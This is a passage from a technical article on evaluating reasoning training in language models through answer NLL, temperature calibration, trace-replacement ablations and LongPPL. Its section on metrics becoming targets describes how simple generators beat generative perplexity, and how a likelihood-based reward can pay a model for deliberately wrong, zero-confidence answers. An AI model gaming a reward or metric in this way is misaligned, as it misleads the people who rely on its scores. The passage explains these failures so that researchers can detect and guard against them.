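Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RL with checkable rewards makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. Fitting a temperature shows how much of a difference in NLL comes from a general excess of confidence. In a two-choice test, Veličković and colleagues treat temperature as a change in confidence from c to

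c′ = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

At T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

*EpiCaR* (2026) fits one temperature for each model family and dataset by minimizing the NLL on 500 separate validation items. For a before-and-after comparison, each version of the model needs its own temperature. The researcher should sample the traces at temperature 1, keep them fixed and rescale only the scores of the answer tokens. Otherwise the fitted temperature would change the reasoning as well as the confidence.

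Suppose RL raises the NLL on the test problems from 0.70 to 0.82, but the NLL with fitted temperatures falls from 0.68 to 0.55. Overconfidence then explains why the model appeared to get worse. If the fitted NLL also rose, the model might rank the right answers lower, or its overconfidence might vary between problems in a way that one temperature can't correct.

A temperature fitted on one task may not suit another. In *BALAR* (2026), every fitted temperature was above 1 on one task, which indicates overconfidence, and below 1 on another. Changing the temperature is also only one way to concentrate probability. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), accuracy rose 13.5 points after RL. Adjusting the temperature to match the entropy before RL explained only 1.6 of those points, while an estimate that attributed all the lost variety in answers to sharpening explained 10.2. A small temperature effect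 is therefore weak evidence that RL taught the model something new.

### Replacing the trace

A researcher can test whether the content of a trace matters by replacing it and scoring the answer again. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this for four open reasoning models, using accuracy as the score. They edited the finished trace and then forced the model to answer at once. Replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, which shows that the models needed something in their traces.

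Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, probably because one sentence still stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as removing the trace. Truncating the trace gave similar results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

| Share of the trace kept | Problems where the kept part already states the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
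| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

A high answer likelihood after a complete trace may mean only that the model can copy the answer from the trace. A useful control is to delete the answer wherever it appears, as *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) does in one of its edits. A reasonable likelihood test would compare four conditions: the full trace, the full trace without the answer, an empty trace, and a trace of similar length from an unrelated problem. If the unrelated trace lowers the NLL as much as the real one does, the real trace's content isn't responsible for the drop.

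These edits test whether the model uses the trace, not whether the reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on traces swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace but still solved 82% of problems like those in training. The likelihood of the trace is no better as a test of logic. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) used probability-based scores to choose among several solutions. Shuffling the steps or cutting off the end hardly changed the accuracy of the choices.

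### Looking beyond the mean

A histogram of the NLL per problem shows whether a few problems dominate the average. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and every answer has an NLL of 0.70 before training. After training, 95 answers have an NLL of 0.20 and five have an NLL of 12. The mean rises from 0.70 to 0.79, and the five problems account for 76% of the new mean. Yet sampled accuracy under exact matching rises from 50% to 78%.

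The researcher should read the problems with the highest NLL before interpreting them. They may be confident mistakes, but they may also be dataset errors, equivalent answers written in another form, or traces that reached the length limit. Leaving out problems only because their NLL is high would hide the overconfidence that the metric is meant to detect.

When the scored text is long, the average may also hide the few tokens that determine whether the text is right. LongPPL, by Fang and colleagues, scores only the tokens that depend on distant text. It keeps a token if its log-probability rises by more than 2 when the reference model is given the full text instead of only the last 4,096 tokens. The token's log-probability given the full text must also be above −2 (a probability of about 0.135).

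The next table applies both thresholds to three invented tokens.

| Token | Probability with full text | Probability with recent text only | Gain | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | No, the gain is too small |
| 7316 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 | Yes |
| sundial | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.00 | No, still too hard to predict |

Fang and colleagues checked the selection on a retrieval test with known answer tokens. The gain alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy, and both thresholds together reached 98.2%. A version that weighted all tokens by their gain instead of discarding most of them had a correlation of −0.43 with LongBench scores, far weaker than the standard version's. The measure is unstable when few tokens remain, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten left.

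LongPPL is less suitable for short reasoning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* reduced the recent-text window to 64 and 256 tokens, but its traces fitted well within both. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds decisive tokens another way, by comparing each token's log-probability before and after RL. Replacing the tokens selected by this difference recovered the RL model's accuracy with fewer replacements than other measures needed. But it would be circular to select tokens because one RL model favours them and then evaluate that model on how well it predicts them, so the tokens should be selected using a separate training run.

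### When the metric becomes the target

A metric that predicts quality among ordinary models can fail once developers optimize it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows this for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel. The held-out likelihood of these models is usually too hard to compute, so researchers instead measure generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of a model's generated text under a different, frozen model, typically GPT-2 Large. It differs from held-out NLL because the model under test generates the text and does not supply the probabilities.

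If G is the distribution of generated texts and R is the scoring model, the expected NLL of a text is

H(G) + KL(G‖R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generated texts, so a model can improve its score by producing less varied output. A model gets the best possible score by always writing the single text with the highest likelihood under R. Researchers often also check the variety of tokens within each sample, but this doesn't detect a model that writes the same varied text every time.

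Franca and Tong built four generators that required no training. One, Periodic-400, repeats the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order. The table compares it with real text and two trained models. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of texts resembles real ones, and the best score is 1.

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Token entropy within a sample | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
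| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 beats Plaid on perplexity and has the highest entropy in the table, but its output is meaningless. Franca and Tong recommend combining quality judgements with measures of variety and similarity to real text. They also suggest checking that any new metric ranks such naive generators last. This test takes little effort and is worth adopting more widely.

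Held-out answer NLL is harder to game because the model can't choose an easier answer to be scored on, but the model can still learn the format or hedge between plausible answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that a log-likelihood score has no lower limit and can encourage wrong answers. Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer, plus the log-probability that its stated confidence gives to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. A likelihood reward therefore needs a check that training did not optimize, such as accuracy on new problems or the human judgements that Gurung and Lapata collected for stories.

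### Auditing an invented claim

Suppose a developer reports that "held-out answer NLL fell 15% after reasoning training". If accurate, this shows only that the geometric mean probability of the reference answers rose under the developer's scoring procedure. It doesn't show that the model solves more problems, because different kinds of change could lower the NLL by the same amount.

| What changed | NLL | Problems solved |
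|---|---|---|
| The model uses the dataset's answer format 90% of the time instead of 80% | 0.79 → 0.67 | 57% → 57%, if the checker accepts any format |
| Two equally likely traces give the answer probabilities of 0.67 and 0.38 instead of 0.80 and 0.25, scored one trace at a time | 0.80 → 0.68 | 52.5% → 52.5% |
| In a two-choice test, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.54 | 80% → 77% |

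Before claiming better task performance, the developer would need to report:

- The NLL before and after, with its unit. A fall from 4.0 to 3.4 lowers perplexity by 45%, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.68 lowers it by 11%.
- Greedy and sampled accuracy on the same problems, with a checker that accepts equivalent answers. With one attempt at each of 500 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a small gain would need more problems or more attempts.
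- The NLL with 32 traces for both versions of the model, and the variation between training runs.
- The NLL and accuracy of a copy trained on the same problems to answer directly, which would show how much of the improvement requires reasoning.
- The NLL with fitted temperatures and with unrelated traces, if the developer wants to attribute the improvement to better reasoning rather than calibration or format.

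If accuracy also rose by more than the variation between runs, the developer could claim better performance on this kind of problem. To claim better reasoning in general, the developer would need to make the same comparison on tasks unlike the training problems.
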